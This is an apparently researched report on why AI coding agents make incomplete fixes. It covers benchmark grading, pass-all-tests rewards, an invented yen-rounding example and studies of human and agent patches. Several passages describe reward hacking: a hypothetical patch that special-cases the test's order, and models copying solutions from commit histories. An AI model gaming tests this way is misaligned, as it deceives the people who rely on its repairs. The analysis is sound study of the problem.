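# Why AI agents fix the visible part of a problem and miss its other consequences

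## What a repair has to cover and what its graders check

A coding agent is an AI model that works on a programming task in many steps, using tools such as a search command, an editor and a test runner. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*, the launch note for one such agent, lists the usual jobs: writing features, fixing bugs, answering questions about a codebase and proposing changes for a person to review. At the end, the agent hands over a patch, the set of lines it has added, removed or altered. Programmers read a patch as a diff, which shows those lines against the old text.

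Agents have become very good at writing patches that pass tests. When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set language models to work on 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests, the best model resolved 1.96% of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, a later and harder collection, the leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. (The same audit judged about 30% of the tasks broken, so the exact figure deserves little weight.)

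A change can pass the tests without fully repairing the program, because a fault can have effects far from where someone noticed it. Other code may call the faulty function, a database may hold values that the function computed last year, and a manual may describe the old behaviour. Repairs can also have distant effects. *Change Impact Graphs*, which presents a method for tracing them, starts from the observation that a code change can cause failures in parts of a program that nobody edited. The impact set of a change is all the parts that must also be changed or checked because of it.

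The required consequences of a repair are everything a correct repair must change and everything it must leave working. An incomplete fix is a patch that removes the reported symptom but leaves at least one required change undone. A regression is behaviour that worked before a patch and fails after it.

### How tests grade a patch

To build their benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and dropped every task in which no test went from failing to passing. Tests that make this switch are called fail-to-pass tests. Pass-to-pass tests, which succeed both before and after, are meant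 to catch regressions. The developers' own fix is the reference patch, which is used to validate the tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how patches are graded on a human-screened subset of 500 tasks. The agent receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests, which are therefore called hidden tests. The grader runs both sets of tests on the finished patch and rejects it if any test in either set fails. Some newer benchmarks use two tiers of tests. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) scores each patch on public tests and on private ones kept outside the agent's workspace.

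SWE-bench tasks have a median of 51 tests beyond the fail-to-pass ones to guard against regressions. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the benchmark runs only the tests in files that the developers' own test changes touched. If the developers put their new test in the file for invoices, a test for refunds in another file never runs. The grading therefore covers roughly the behavior that the original developers were considering when they wrote their tests.

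A test that fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference patch may still accept a wrong patch (a false positive) or reject a different correct one (a false negative). *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore evaluates agent-written test suites on whether they accept other correct patches and reject wrong ones from real agent runs.

False negatives are fairly common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a sound repair that uses any other name fails. Of the 138 hard tasks OpenAI audited, 35.5% had tests that enforced unstated details like this. False positives matter more for missed consequences. OpenAI's later audit identified one source of them as low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete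 fixes through.

### The same checks as a reward

Developers also train agents on these checks. In outcome-based training, a form of reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the final result and not on the steps taken. The training recipe in *SWE-Master* (2026) pays 1 if the patch passes all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and 0 otherwise. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this the standard recipe and write it as a product:

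$$R(p) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} o_t(p)$$

Here $o_t(p)$ is 1 if patch $p$ passes test $t$ and 0 if it fails. Training raises the probability of the kinds of run that earned more reward. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that this reward reduces a long run of searching, inspecting, editing and verifying to one signal of success or failure.

Preference training rewards a model according to people's judgements, taken either directly from their reactions or from a second model trained to predict them. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind Codex, both to write code that matches human preferences in style and pull requests and to rerun tests until they pass. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns users' responses to its agent into reward signals and can ship a retrained version every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). In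 this report, a "visible check" is any test, reading of the diff or user judgement that decides whether a repair is accepted or rewarded, even if the agent never sees it.

### An invented example: yen on an invoice

A hypothetical online shop sells in yen, euros and dollars. Euro and dollar totals have two decimals, but yen totals must be whole numbers. The shop's code uses one shared function to round every total to two decimals. When a customer buys three items at ¥333 each plus 10% tax, the invoice page shows ¥1,098.90 instead of ¥1,099. The shop's owner tells a coding agent that yen totals come out wrong, gives this invoice as an example, and asks for a fix.

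The invoice page, refunds, a nightly export, the receipt e-mail and the tax report all call the shared function. All five are wrong for yen and must change. The sixth required change is to recompute the old yen totals in the database, which keeps a copy of every total from the day of sale. Totals in euros and dollars must keep their cents. The export must also keep its format, because the accounting and warehouse programs that read it require every amount as text with two digits after the point. The corrected total therefore has to reach them as 1099.00.

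The shop's hidden tests cover two of these eight points. A fail-to-pass test checks the yen total on the invoice page, and a pass-to-pass test checks that amounts in two-decimal currencies haven't changed. Three different patches pass both tests.

Patch A adds a special case to the invoice page that rounds amounts to a whole number if the currency is yen. It doesn't change the shared function, so refunds, exports, e-mails and tax reports are still wrong.

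Patch B corrects the shared function, which now looks up how many decimals each currency has. All five callers get the right total, but the totals already stored stay wrong, so a clerk who looks up an old order still sees ¥1,098.90.

Patch C makes all six changes by correcting the function and recomputing the stored totals. But it also makes the function return yen as a whole number, so the export now contains 1099 without the two digits for hundredths. The accounting program ignores any decimal point and reads the last two digits as hundredths, so it books the sale at ¥10.99.

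| Required consequence | Do the tests check it? | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice page: whole yen | yes | right | right | right |
| Refunds: whole yen | no | wrong | right | right |
| Export: whole yen | no | wrong | right | right |
| Receipt e-mail: whole yen | no | wrong | right | right |
| Tax report: whole yen | no | wrong | right | right |
| Stored totals: whole yen | no | wrong | wrong | right |
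| Two-decimal currencies: same as before | yes | right | right | right |
| Format other programs receive: same as before | no | right | right | wrong |

Under the pass-all-tests reward, each of the three patches earns 1, as would a fourth patch that got all eight points right. Diff length is also a poor measure of how much a patch fixes, since patch B might correct five outputs by changing five lines in a single file.

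Real repairs go wrong in similar ways. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, examined 243 failed attempts on SWE-bench Verified by three leading models of late 2025. One task in Django, a web framework, called for a new parameter on every kind of database constraint. The models changed the base class and nearby subclasses but missed one in the folder for the PostgreSQL database. In astropy, an astronomy library, Claude's repair for one type of decimal number also converted arrays of true-or-false values into decimals, a regression much like patch C's. Both patches were graded as failures because the tests covered the affected code, but they could have passed narrower tests.

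Software engineers distinguished these two ways of failing long before language models wrote patches. *Automated Bug Neighborhood Analysis for Identifying Incomplete Bug Fixes* (Kim, Sinha and colleagues, 2010) counts a fix as incomplete when a related manifestation of the bug remains. *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (Gu, Barr and colleagues, 2010) defines a fix's coverage as the set of bug-triggering inputs it handles correctly, and its disruption as the set of other inputs on which the program no longer behaves as intended. An ideal fix covers every bug-triggering input and causes no disruption.

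Their example comes from Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, where one bug took three fixes in three months. The first fix skipped one kind of call, and the programmer left a comment admitting they had no idea what to do about it. The second fix handled those calls but failed the regression tests.

Gu and colleagues rank one fix above another only if it covers at least as much and disrupts no more. They compare sets of program inputs, which leave out data that an old version has already stored. If the rule is applied instead to the eight points of the invoice example, patch B ranks above patch A. The rule cannot rank B against C, because C covers more but also disrupts more.

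### Cheating and misread requests

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it stands for, whether or not the model intends it. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of models that "game" rules or objectives in unintended ways. If training rewards patch A, that is reward hacking in the broad sense, even if the agent treated the special case as a full repair. Deliberate cheating also requires the agent to pursue the grade instead of the repair. In the invented shop, a cheating patch might check for the order used in the test and return 1099 only for that order.

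Agents can also cheat by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had taken solutions from the projects' commit histories. The *SWE-Master* recipe blocks the commands `git log` and `git show` during training to prevent this. Preventing copying would do little about missed consequences, because a copied reference patch may well be complete, and agents that write their own patches may still leave them badly incomplete.

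Misunderstanding the request is a different kind of failure. If the agent thought the owner wanted fewer decimals everywhere, it would round the euro totals too, and the pass-to-pass test would catch the error. Jiang and colleagues describe a real misreading in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where the person reporting a bug had tentatively suggested capping certain threshold values at 1. Gemini included the cap in its patch. The developers ignored the suggestion and set the first threshold to infinity, because the curve has to start at the point (0, 0).

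Jiang and colleagues attribute 71 of the 243 failures to problem understanding and 17 to incomplete scope, a label they use only when the agent neither inspected nor edited a place that needed changing. A patch that edits the right place but misses some cases in its logic is labeled a partial fix. Each failure gets only one label, for the earliest decisive error, so a misreading that also led to a missed caller counts only as problem understanding. Whether a repair is incomplete also depends on how the request is worded. If the owner had asked for a change to the invoice page only, patch A would have been complete and patch B would have gone too far.

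### The hypothesis

A repair has a set of required consequences, $K$, and the visible checks cover a subset of them, $V$. The hypothesis is that when $V$ leaves out part of $K$, training on those checks favours repairs that handle only $V$. This does not require the agent to see the tests or to leave the rest undone on purpose.

The word "favours" can be read as a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that training puts no direct pressure on the unchecked part of a repair. This follows from the reward formula, which gives the same value to every patch that gets $V$ right. The strong claim is that training makes agents stop earlier than they otherwise would. Equal rewards cannot produce that by themselves, so the strong claim also requires that going further lowers an agent's expected reward.

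Training plausibly discourages agents from repairing more than the visible problem. Searching for other callers uses up steps, and the *SWE-Master* recipe halves the reward of a successful run that hits its limit on time, turns or tokens. Extra edits also risk breaking a pass-to-pass test. Xu and colleagues observe that when the reward is the share of tests passed, the penalty for regressions can outweigh the gain from progress and discourage agents from making any changes.

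But training on partial tests could also encourage general repairs. Suppose the shop had fail-to-pass tests for the invoice page, the receipt e-mail and the tax report. Patch B would pass them with one edit, while patch A's approach would need a special case in three places. Training could then reward the shared repair, and refunds would come out right even though no test covered them. If so, agents should mostly miss consequences that neither the tests nor the natural general repair covers, such as the stored totals and the format that other programs receive.

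A direct test of the strong reading would train two copies of the same model, one on narrow checks and the other on wide ones, and compare how they handle the consequences that the narrow checks leave out. An incomplete fix from a trained agent is weak evidence on its own, because the agent may have lacked the ability or access to the database, been told to keep the change small, or been running at a low effort setting. The Rhino programmer also left a repair incomplete, without any training on hidden tests.

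## Incomplete fixes made by human programmers

The Rhino case was not unusual. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. For bugs in concurrent code, where several tasks run at once, the figure was 39%. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, reports that almost half of the incorrect fixes could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. These percentages include both fixes that left part of a bug in place and fixes that created a new one.

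An easier way to count incomplete fixes is to look for bug numbers that appear in several commits (recorded sets of changes). Programmers usually put a bug's number in the commit message, so a repeated number suggests that the first fix wasn't enough. Park and colleagues used this method in 2012 on Mozilla and two parts of Eclipse, a programming environment, and found that 22.5% to 32.8% of resolved bugs had taken more than one attempt. An, Khomh and Adams, in *Supplementary Bug Fixes vs. Re-opened Bugs*, repeated the count on five projects and got 10.3% to 26.9%. The lowest figure is for the browser engine WebKit, where many commit messages cite a revision number instead of a bug number, so the method misses follow-ups.

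The rule also counts commits that don't correct anything. One example in the replication is a Mozilla request to build some directories in parallel. A commit in October 2008 did this for the layout directories. A second commit extended it to more of the build system a year later, and a third repaired the resulting breakage three days after that. All three have the same bug number, though the first may have done what its author intended. Developers re-opened only 21.6% to 33.8% of the bugs that had follow-up commits, so in most cases nobody formally declared the first fix a failure.

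In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) gathered fixes for 3,094 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and searched each project's history for later commits that cited the same vulnerability or the original commit. They found more than one commit for 22% of the vulnerabilities. They set aside those whose commits all arrived within 24 hours, treating them as single repairs delivered in pieces, and examined 50 of the remaining 440. The first fix was incomplete in 26 of the 50 and introduced new errors in 17, including four where it was also incomplete.

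Extrapolated to all security fixes, this suggests that about 7% are incomplete and about 5% are regressive. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone could put the incomplete share anywhere from roughly 5% to 9%. Both estimates are probably low, since the search misses follow-ups that don't cite the earlier work.

The median time to a follow-up was 181.5 days for the incomplete fixes and 33 days for the regressions. A plausible reason is that users complain when a regression breaks something that used to work, while an incomplete fix removes the reported symptom, so nobody has much reason to look again.

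The largest and most recent count is in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* by Qi, Li and Wang (2026). They found 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches in the US National Vulnerability Database, of which 1,646 had more than one patch. They judged the first patch incomplete for 641 vulnerabilities, or 2.6% of the 25,113.

That is well below 7%, but the two studies count different things. Qi and colleagues used only the patches listed in the database. Its analysts rarely return to an entry after publishing it, as Li and Paxson point out, so late follow-ups tend to be missing. On the other hand, Qi and colleagues give timings for 518 incomplete fixes, and 336 of those had their last patch within a day. Li and Paxson would have excluded those 336.

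### Missed locations and faulty repairs

A fix can fall short because the programmer repaired one affected place but not another (a missed location), or because the repair doesn't fully work where it was made (a faulty repair). The shop's patch A, which corrected only the invoice page, is an example of a missed location.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, divided failed fixes in the Linux kernel along these lines. They searched 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect" and ended up with 26 cases. In 11, the first patch hadn't repaired all the original defects. In the other 15 it had repaired them wrongly or introduced new ones. Since the search looked only for known failures, it gives no rate. (The paper does quote a rate of 12% from Li and Paxson, apparently by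 adding their 7% and 5%, which counts fixes with both faults twice.)

A patch for a 2016 vulnerability corrected a flaw in several file systems but missed the same flaw in tmpfs, a file system that keeps its files in memory, which needed its own patch later. In another case, drivers for digital-television receivers accepted messages longer than the six bytes reserved for them. The patch corrected the limit in several drivers, but others in the same part of the kernel had no length check.

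A fix can also become incomplete later, when new code is added. In 2017 kernel developers patched a memory flaw separately for a dozen processor architectures. In 2018 developers added support for another architecture, NDS32. They had reused existing code without carrying over the patch, so NDS32 had the same vulnerability.

Some faulty fixes do more harm than the original bug. In one case, the kernel was missing a check on the names of network devices, so an illegal name could crash it. The first patch called a function that returns zero or a positive number when a name is valid, but the programmer treated only zero as success. The patched kernel rejected most valid names.

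The relative frequency of the two failures is unknown, and the counts in the 2026 study are not a reliable guide to it. Qi and colleagues count 641 vulnerabilities whose first patch did not fully correct the flaw and only 30 with separate patches for different locations in the same branch (one line of a project's development). But they group patches by vulnerability number, and a missed location often gets a new number when someone finds it. The 26 kernel cases, for instance, cover 52 numbers. Another 830 vulnerabilities had patches on different branches or in different projects, but many of those patches are routine, because maintainers who support several versions have to port each fix.

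### One flaw, two patches

A 2012 vulnerability in XFS, a Linux file system, shows how a sensible repair can cover only part of a flaw. XFS stores lists of who may use each file. To load a list, the kernel reads the number of entries from the disk into a variable called `count` and reserves memory for that many. If a damaged or malicious disk supplied an enormous number, the calculation of how much memory to reserve could overflow, meaning that the result is too large for the space meant to hold it and comes out wrong.

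The first patch added the obvious check. If `count` is greater than a fixed maximum, the kernel reports a corrupted file system and stops.

The number on the disk is an unsigned 32-bit integer, so it can be anything from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The programmer who wrote the original code had declared `count` as a signed integer, which uses half of its possible values for negative numbers. Any number from $2^{31}$ upwards therefore turns negative when the kernel stores it:

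$$\text{count} = n - 2^{32} \quad \text{for } n \ge 2^{31}$$

The new check rejected a value of one million from the disk, but a value of three billion was stored in `count` as −1,294,967,296, which is below the maximum, so the kernel continued. Eighteen days later, a second patch changed the declaration from `int` to `unsigned int`, and the check then worked for every value.

The first patch changed the right function. In Gu and colleagues' terms, it had partial coverage and no reported disruption. The half-repaired code would have passed a fail-to-pass test with a count of one million. A programmer who thought to test three billion would probably have noticed the signed variable too, so tests written by whoever wrote the fix are likely to miss the same cases as the fix.

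### Why fixes stay unfinished

Duplicated code is one common cause of incomplete fixes. *A Characterization Study of Repeated Bug Fixes* (Yue, Meng and Wang, 2017) found that 15% to 20% of bugs needed the same or a similar change in several places. In one kernel file, three functions leaked information because they didn't clear a block of memory before copying it out. Programmers took three commits to add the same short fix to all three functions.

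Searching for copies of vulnerable code finds only some of the other places that need fixing. Qi and colleagues gave two detection tools the first patch for a vulnerability and tested whether they could recognise the other places that later needed patching. The better tool, FIRE, found 52% of them, compared with 90% in its developers' own evaluation. The copies often no longer matched closely. According to Liu and colleagues, Park and colleagues had already warned that searching for similar code can't prevent every incomplete fix. Park and colleagues traced some incomplete fixes to changes that programmers forgot to port, but others to mishandled conditions and unfinished restructuring.

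The wording of a bug report can also contribute to an incomplete fix. According to Qi and colleagues, a vulnerability report often describes a single route of attack, and the vendor patches that route before discovering others. A programmer who doesn't know which other code calls the faulty function has little information beyond the report.

Deadlines make incomplete fixes more likely. According to *Incorrect bug fixes*, programmers under time pressure have little chance to think about side effects and often don't check whether the same change is needed elsewhere. Testers concentrate on showing that the reported bug is gone. Sometimes a partial fix is a reasonable choice. When the learning platform Chamilo had an upload vulnerability, its developers first blocked direct access to the upload folders, then added a proper filter for dangerous files 16 days later.

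The evidence is mixed on whether unfamiliarity with the code leads to incorrect fixes. Yin and colleagues report that 27% of incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files involved, but this figure means little without the share of correct fixes that came from such developers. Among the multi-patch vulnerabilities, almost every first patch that created a new vulnerability came from a founder, core developer or early collaborator. This finding also lacks a comparison, and senior people may write most of the security patches.

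### Programmers working to a visible test

Most of this evidence comes from project histories, where outsiders have to guess why a programmer stopped where they did. Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues observed the process more directly in *How Developers Diagnose and Repair Software Bugs*. They paid eleven professional engineers and one researcher to repair 27 real bugs in `find` and `grep`, two small command-line tools. For each bug, they gave participants a short report, a failing test and a large suite of regression tests, and instructed them to make sure that their patch passed the failing test.

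Of the 291 patches participants submitted, 97% passed the test, but the researchers judged only 58% correct after reviewing the code. More than half of the incorrect patches broke something that had worked before, about a fifth were incomplete, and another fifth treated only the symptom, for example by deleting the internal check that had been failing. Participants mentioned running the existing regression tests for only one patch in ten, though some may have run them without saying so.

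Participants were more likely to write a correct patch after they had worked on more bugs in the same tool. Those who patched a bug correctly had spent about 25% longer diagnosing it than those who patched it incorrectly. The published version of the study, *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017), cautions that the results may not carry over to large or distributed programs.

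The experiment is the closest human counterpart to grading an agent on a fail-to-pass test. Far more fixes passed the test than were correct, even though no reinforcement learning was involved. The experiment doesn't show that the test caused this gap, because no group worked without one. The project histories have a similar limitation. Professional programmers also work towards visible checks, such as a reviewer's approval or a closed bug report, so the histories don't show how often their fixes would fail if nothing rewarded them for stopping.

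### Imitation of human patches

Language models learn from large amounts of public code, which includes many of these patches. Qi and colleagues left large language models out of a test of vulnerability detectors because the patches come from public databases and the models may already have seen them. A model that has learned to write patches as programmers do could also have learned to make the same omissions.

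A model that imitates human programmers could produce incomplete fixes even where the programmers completed the repair. Common advice for Git, the usual system for recording code changes, is to keep commits small. In 128 of the multi-patch vulnerabilities, developers recorded changelogs, tests or other documentation separately from the fix. A model trained on individual commits would learn from code fixes that lack these updates, even though the full repair included them. Models could also learn to check for what a first fix missed, since follow-up patches are public too and some of their messages explain the omission. None of these studies measured which of the two behaviors models learn from such histories.

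Agents can also learn human omissions through their reward. If a developer's tests miss the same cases as the developer's fix, an agent trained on those tests earns full reward for a fix that misses them too. Imitation and training on tests then both encourage the same omission, so it is hard to tell which one caused it by examining the trained agent.

If imitation explains most incomplete fixes, a model should leave about as much undone before reinforcement learning as after it, on bugs that it can repair at both stages. If the reward adds to the problem, omissions on those bugs should become more frequent as training goes on. Comparing an agent's failure rate with the 7% for human security fixes would not show whether the reward adds to the problem, because the two rates measure different things. The human patches had already been accepted into their projects, often after review, and the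 7% counts only failures that someone later noticed. Benchmarks usually judge an agent's patch as first submitted.

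## What coding agents' repairs leave undone

An agent's patch can miss other places that need the same change, other inputs that trigger the same fault, a rule the rest of the program depends on, or the cause behind the symptom. These omissions overlap. In the invented shop, patch A missed four other places because it did not change the shared rounding function that caused the fault. Missed places are the easiest to measure because researchers can compare the files an agent edited with those the developers edited.

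### Other places that need the same change

Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested four agents on 404 bugs, 372 from Java projects and 32 from the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. The official fix for each bug changed at least two separate blocks of code. The agents were Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen Code with Qwen3-Coder-Flash. Each agent attempted every bug once, for a total of 1,616 runs. The prompt contained the bug report and an instruction to get every test to pass. The agents could run the tests, including the failing ones, while they worked.

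Claude Code repaired 93% of the bugs, Codex 87%, Gemini CLI 43% and Qwen Code 27%. A bug counted as repaired if the full test suite passed. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code ran on small, cheap models. The table groups the results by how far apart the edits in the official fix are.

| Where the edits lie | Bugs | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method or class | 65 | 100% | 92% | 49% | 25% |
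| One file | 201 | 93% | 85% | 50% | 32% |
| Several files in one package | 72 | 88% | 90% | 26% | 19% |
| Distant files | 51 | 92% | 92% | 35% | 24% |
| Scattered across the project | 15 | 87% | 73% | 33% | 13% |

Accuracy tends to fall as the edits spread out, but not steadily. Codex did as well on bugs that needed edits in distant files as on bugs within a single method, but worse on bugs confined to one file. Its accuracy was lowest on the 15 scattered bugs, of which it repaired 11 and Claude Code repaired 13. For the two stronger agents, distance alone explains little of the variation in accuracy.

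Nashid and colleagues also scored how much the edits in each official fix differ from one another. For a fix $P$ with $n$ separate edits $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Div}(P) = \ln(n) \cdot \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(h_i, h_j)$$

Here $d(h_i, h_j)$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much two edits differ in wording, code structure and the file they belong to. Everything after $\ln(n)$ is the average difference over all pairs of edits. The bugs that Claude Code repaired had a mean score of 0.44, against 0.62 for the 29 it didn't repair, and the other agents show the same pattern. But $\ln(n)$ grows with the number of edits, so a high score can come from very different edits or from a large number of them.

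The highest score, 1.599, is for a bug in Jackson Databind, a Java library that converts data to and from JSON. The official fix makes 26 edits in 16 files. Many of the edits are alike, and one repeated change replaces a direct request for an error's message with a call to a shared helper function. The average difference between two edits is only about 0.49, so the score is high mainly because there are 26 of them.

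No agent made all the changes. Claude Code edited 3 of the 16 files. Codex edited 2 of them, plus 2 files that the developers had not changed. Gemini CLI made 51 edits to a single file, and Qwen Code called its tools 86 times without producing a valid patch. Nashid and colleagues suggest that an agent facing a repeated change should first list every place that might need it, then check each one off. The agents could have started that list with a plain text search for the old call.

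A patch could pass the tests without editing every file that the developers had edited. Claude Code passed them on 375 bugs but covered all the developers' files on only 267, so at least 108 of its patches passed with one or more of those files untouched. Some of these patches are sound alternatives. In one case the developers dealt with a possible crash on missing values by changing three files, including a shared comparison function, while Claude Code added checks in the one file where the crash could occur. Nashid and colleagues accept both repairs as correct, but they don't say how many of the other patches match the developers' fixes and how many only satisfy the tests.

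A smaller comparison gave agents less information. In April 2026 an engineer writing for the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines), picked nine Kubernetes bugs that contributors were still fixing. The engineer gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the text of each issue and varied whether it could access the code through a search index, a full local copy, or both. Each of the 27 sessions was limited to five minutes.

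The agents failed most often by making correct but incomplete fixes. On a Windows networking bug, all three set-ups corrected the central fault but missed the changes this required in other files. On a bug in the ordering of container records, the agent with only the search index corrected one sorting routine and missed a second. All three set-ups did well when an issue named the exact file, function and expected behaviour.

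This evidence is thin because one person graded the patches against pull requests that the project hadn't yet accepted, and the published account gives no scores. The time limit probably didn't cause most of the omissions, though, because 25 of the 27 sessions ended with at least 57 seconds left.

In the 404-bug study, failed runs lasted 724 seconds on average, against 286 for successful ones. A place the agent had missed often showed up as a failing test, which gave it a reason to keep working. The Kubernetes agents, by contrast, had only the issue text and usually stopped early. The two experiments used different models and bugs, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if agents work until they see nothing wrong.

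### Other inputs and cases

An agent can edit all the right files and still not finish the repair. Of the 404 bugs, there were 12 that none of the four agents repaired. On seven of those 12, at least one agent had edited every file that the developers changed. Seven of the 12 needed edits in only one file.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar imbalance, with 90 failures in which the agent found the right code but chose a flawed repair, compared with 17 failures of incomplete scope. Partial fixes were the largest group among the 90. GPT-5 produced the most partial fixes of the three models, 21 out of its 91 failures.

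The astropy library can write a table as plain text in a documentation format and read it back. A user got an error when trying to write tables with extra header rows, such as a row of units. Claude's patch made the writing work, but the reading code still looked for data starting at a fixed line, so it tried to read the new header row as numbers and crashed. The developers' fix also recalculates where the data begin. The user had asked only about writing, so Claude would have had to infer that astropy should also be able to read the tables it writes.

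To fix another astropy bug from the 404-bug study, a function had to handle raw bytes as well as text. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all converted the bytes to text at the top of the function and changed nothing below. The developers' fix also updated the comparisons further down. With the agents' patches, the original test still failed, and tests that used to pass broke. Nashid and colleagues recommend that an agent that changes a variable check every later use of it in the function.

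A repair can also miss other operating systems. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, needed to follow a Linux convention for where programs keep their data. In one attempt, GPT-5 wrote a Linux-style folder path directly into the code, which does not follow Windows or macOS conventions. The developers' fix calls a library that returns the right folder for each operating system.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an omitted case was part of the task. In one Django issue, a conversion was reported to crash with a `TypeError`, a standard Python error. The agents wrote patches that caught `TypeError`. The developers' fix also catches `ValueError`, which doesn't appear in the issue, and the agents' patches failed because the hidden tests require both. Jiang and colleagues attribute these failures to the benchmark, because the agents did what they were asked to do.

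They then reran the task with a warning that issue descriptions may be incomplete and that hidden tests often check broader behaviour. All the models then caught both errors, so blaming the earlier failures on an unfair benchmark is slightly too generous. A careful programmer would look for a second kind of error from the same conversion, and the models could handle it once prompted to look.

### Rules that span the program

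Some requirements span several pieces of code. Two files may have to represent the same data in the same way, or every page that changes customer records may have to check who is logged in. An edit can be correct in its own file and still break such a requirement, as patch C did when it changed the format of the shop's export.

Fixing a bug in the Closure Compiler, Google's tool for compressing JavaScript, required coordinated changes in three files. Claude Code and Codex each changed two of them. Their edits altered how the compiler represents the names of an object's properties, but the third file still relied on the old representation. Claude Code's patch fixed all 12 failing tests and Codex's fixed 10, but each caused two new failures in the tests that exercise the third file. Neither agent made the missing edit, although the new failures pointed to it.

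The study's measure of regressions partly hides cases like this. Nashid and colleagues subtract the number of failing tests after a patch from the number before it, so Claude Code's Closure patch counts as an improvement of ten tests. By that measure, Claude Code increased the number of failing tests on only 7 of the 404 bugs. Gemini CLI did so with 11% of the patches that compiled, and single patches broke hundreds of tests in the worst runs of the two weaker agents. When Gemini CLI failed, it spent a larger share of its actions on editing and a smaller share on testing than when it succeeded.

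A repair can miss a rule that the codebase never states. In the web standard HTTP, a HEAD request asks for a page's headers without the page itself. A Django task required the development server to drop the body from its replies to these requests. Gemini's patch dropped the body but skipped the framework's header cleanup, so a reply could still declare a length of zero for a page that isn't empty. The developers' fix also removes the length header. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to missing knowledge of the standard.

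In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) tried to list such rules systematically. They sorted violations into eight categories and built a detector for them. The detector reported 67 violations in 336 pieces of code that two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written for tasks from ten open-source projects.

| What the code gets wrong | A typical case | Found |
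|---|---|---|
| Files, fields and return values | A function promises a result, but one path through it returns nothing | 29 |
| Agreements between files | One file supplies `user_name` and another looks for `username` | 18 |
| Configuration | The code reads a setting that the project never defines | 12 |
| Outside packages | The code imports a package that the project doesn't list | 3 |
| Internal functions | A call doesn't match the function's definition | 3 |
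| Names | The code refers to something that doesn't exist in the project | 2 |
| Control flow | Some of the code can never run | 0 |
| Security checks | A new page lacks the login check that similar pages have | 0 |

Type checkers, which look for mismatched kinds of data without running the program, caught 2 of the 67. Tests and security scanners caught none. Tasks that cut across configuration, data definitions and page routing produced about 45 violations per 100 attempts, compared with 16 for tasks in a single file and 13 for ordinary tasks in several files. As with the better agents' results on distant files, whether the files depend on a shared rule matters more than how many files a change touches.

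Seeing more of the codebase didn't reliably help the models. They produced 8 violations in 96 attempts with only a task description, and 24 in 72 attempts with ten related files to read. But configuration errors disappeared when the models received exactly the files that the real change involved.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence about repairs. Its two models, both now old, wrote code from a description and were not working as agents that could search a project and run its tests. Mothukuri and Parizi confirmed 20 of the 67 violations by hand. For the two largest categories, they instead refined the detector until it stopped raising the false alarms they had noticed.

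The zero for security checks is also only partly reassuring, because the detector compares a page only with groups of at least four similar pages, and only when 90% of them share the same check. If a project applies its login check in one central place, the detector has nothing to compare.

The detector found far more violations when Mothukuri and Parizi ran it on 43 public projects written largely by AI. It found 1,152 in total, with at least one in 35 of the projects. The largest group, 474, concerned outside packages. Some of these may be false alarms, because the detector assumes that a Python package has the same name in the code as in the public package index, which isn't always true. Mothukuri and Parizi didn't run a comparison on projects written by people.

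### The cause behind the symptom

A patch can stop a symptom without fixing its cause. In one of the nine Kubernetes bugs, a storage setup operation could fail with an error because something it was trying to create already existed. The contributors' fix passed this error along in a form the calling code could recognise, and changed that code to tolerate only this error. In all three set-ups, the agent instead suppressed the error at its source.

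The CNCF engineer calls the agents' patch functionally similar to the proper fix but wrong in design. Both versions remove the reported failure, so a test for that failure could well accept either. But with the agents' patch, the calling code gets no signal that anything happened and cannot respond to it. Two of the three agents had also noticed that part of the proper fix was already in the codebase, but they did not make the second change it needed.

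To fix the bug about container records, the agents added a new field to count attempts, although Kubernetes already kept a restart count they could have used. The patches worked, but they left the program with two records of nearly the same information because the agents hadn't looked for an existing count.

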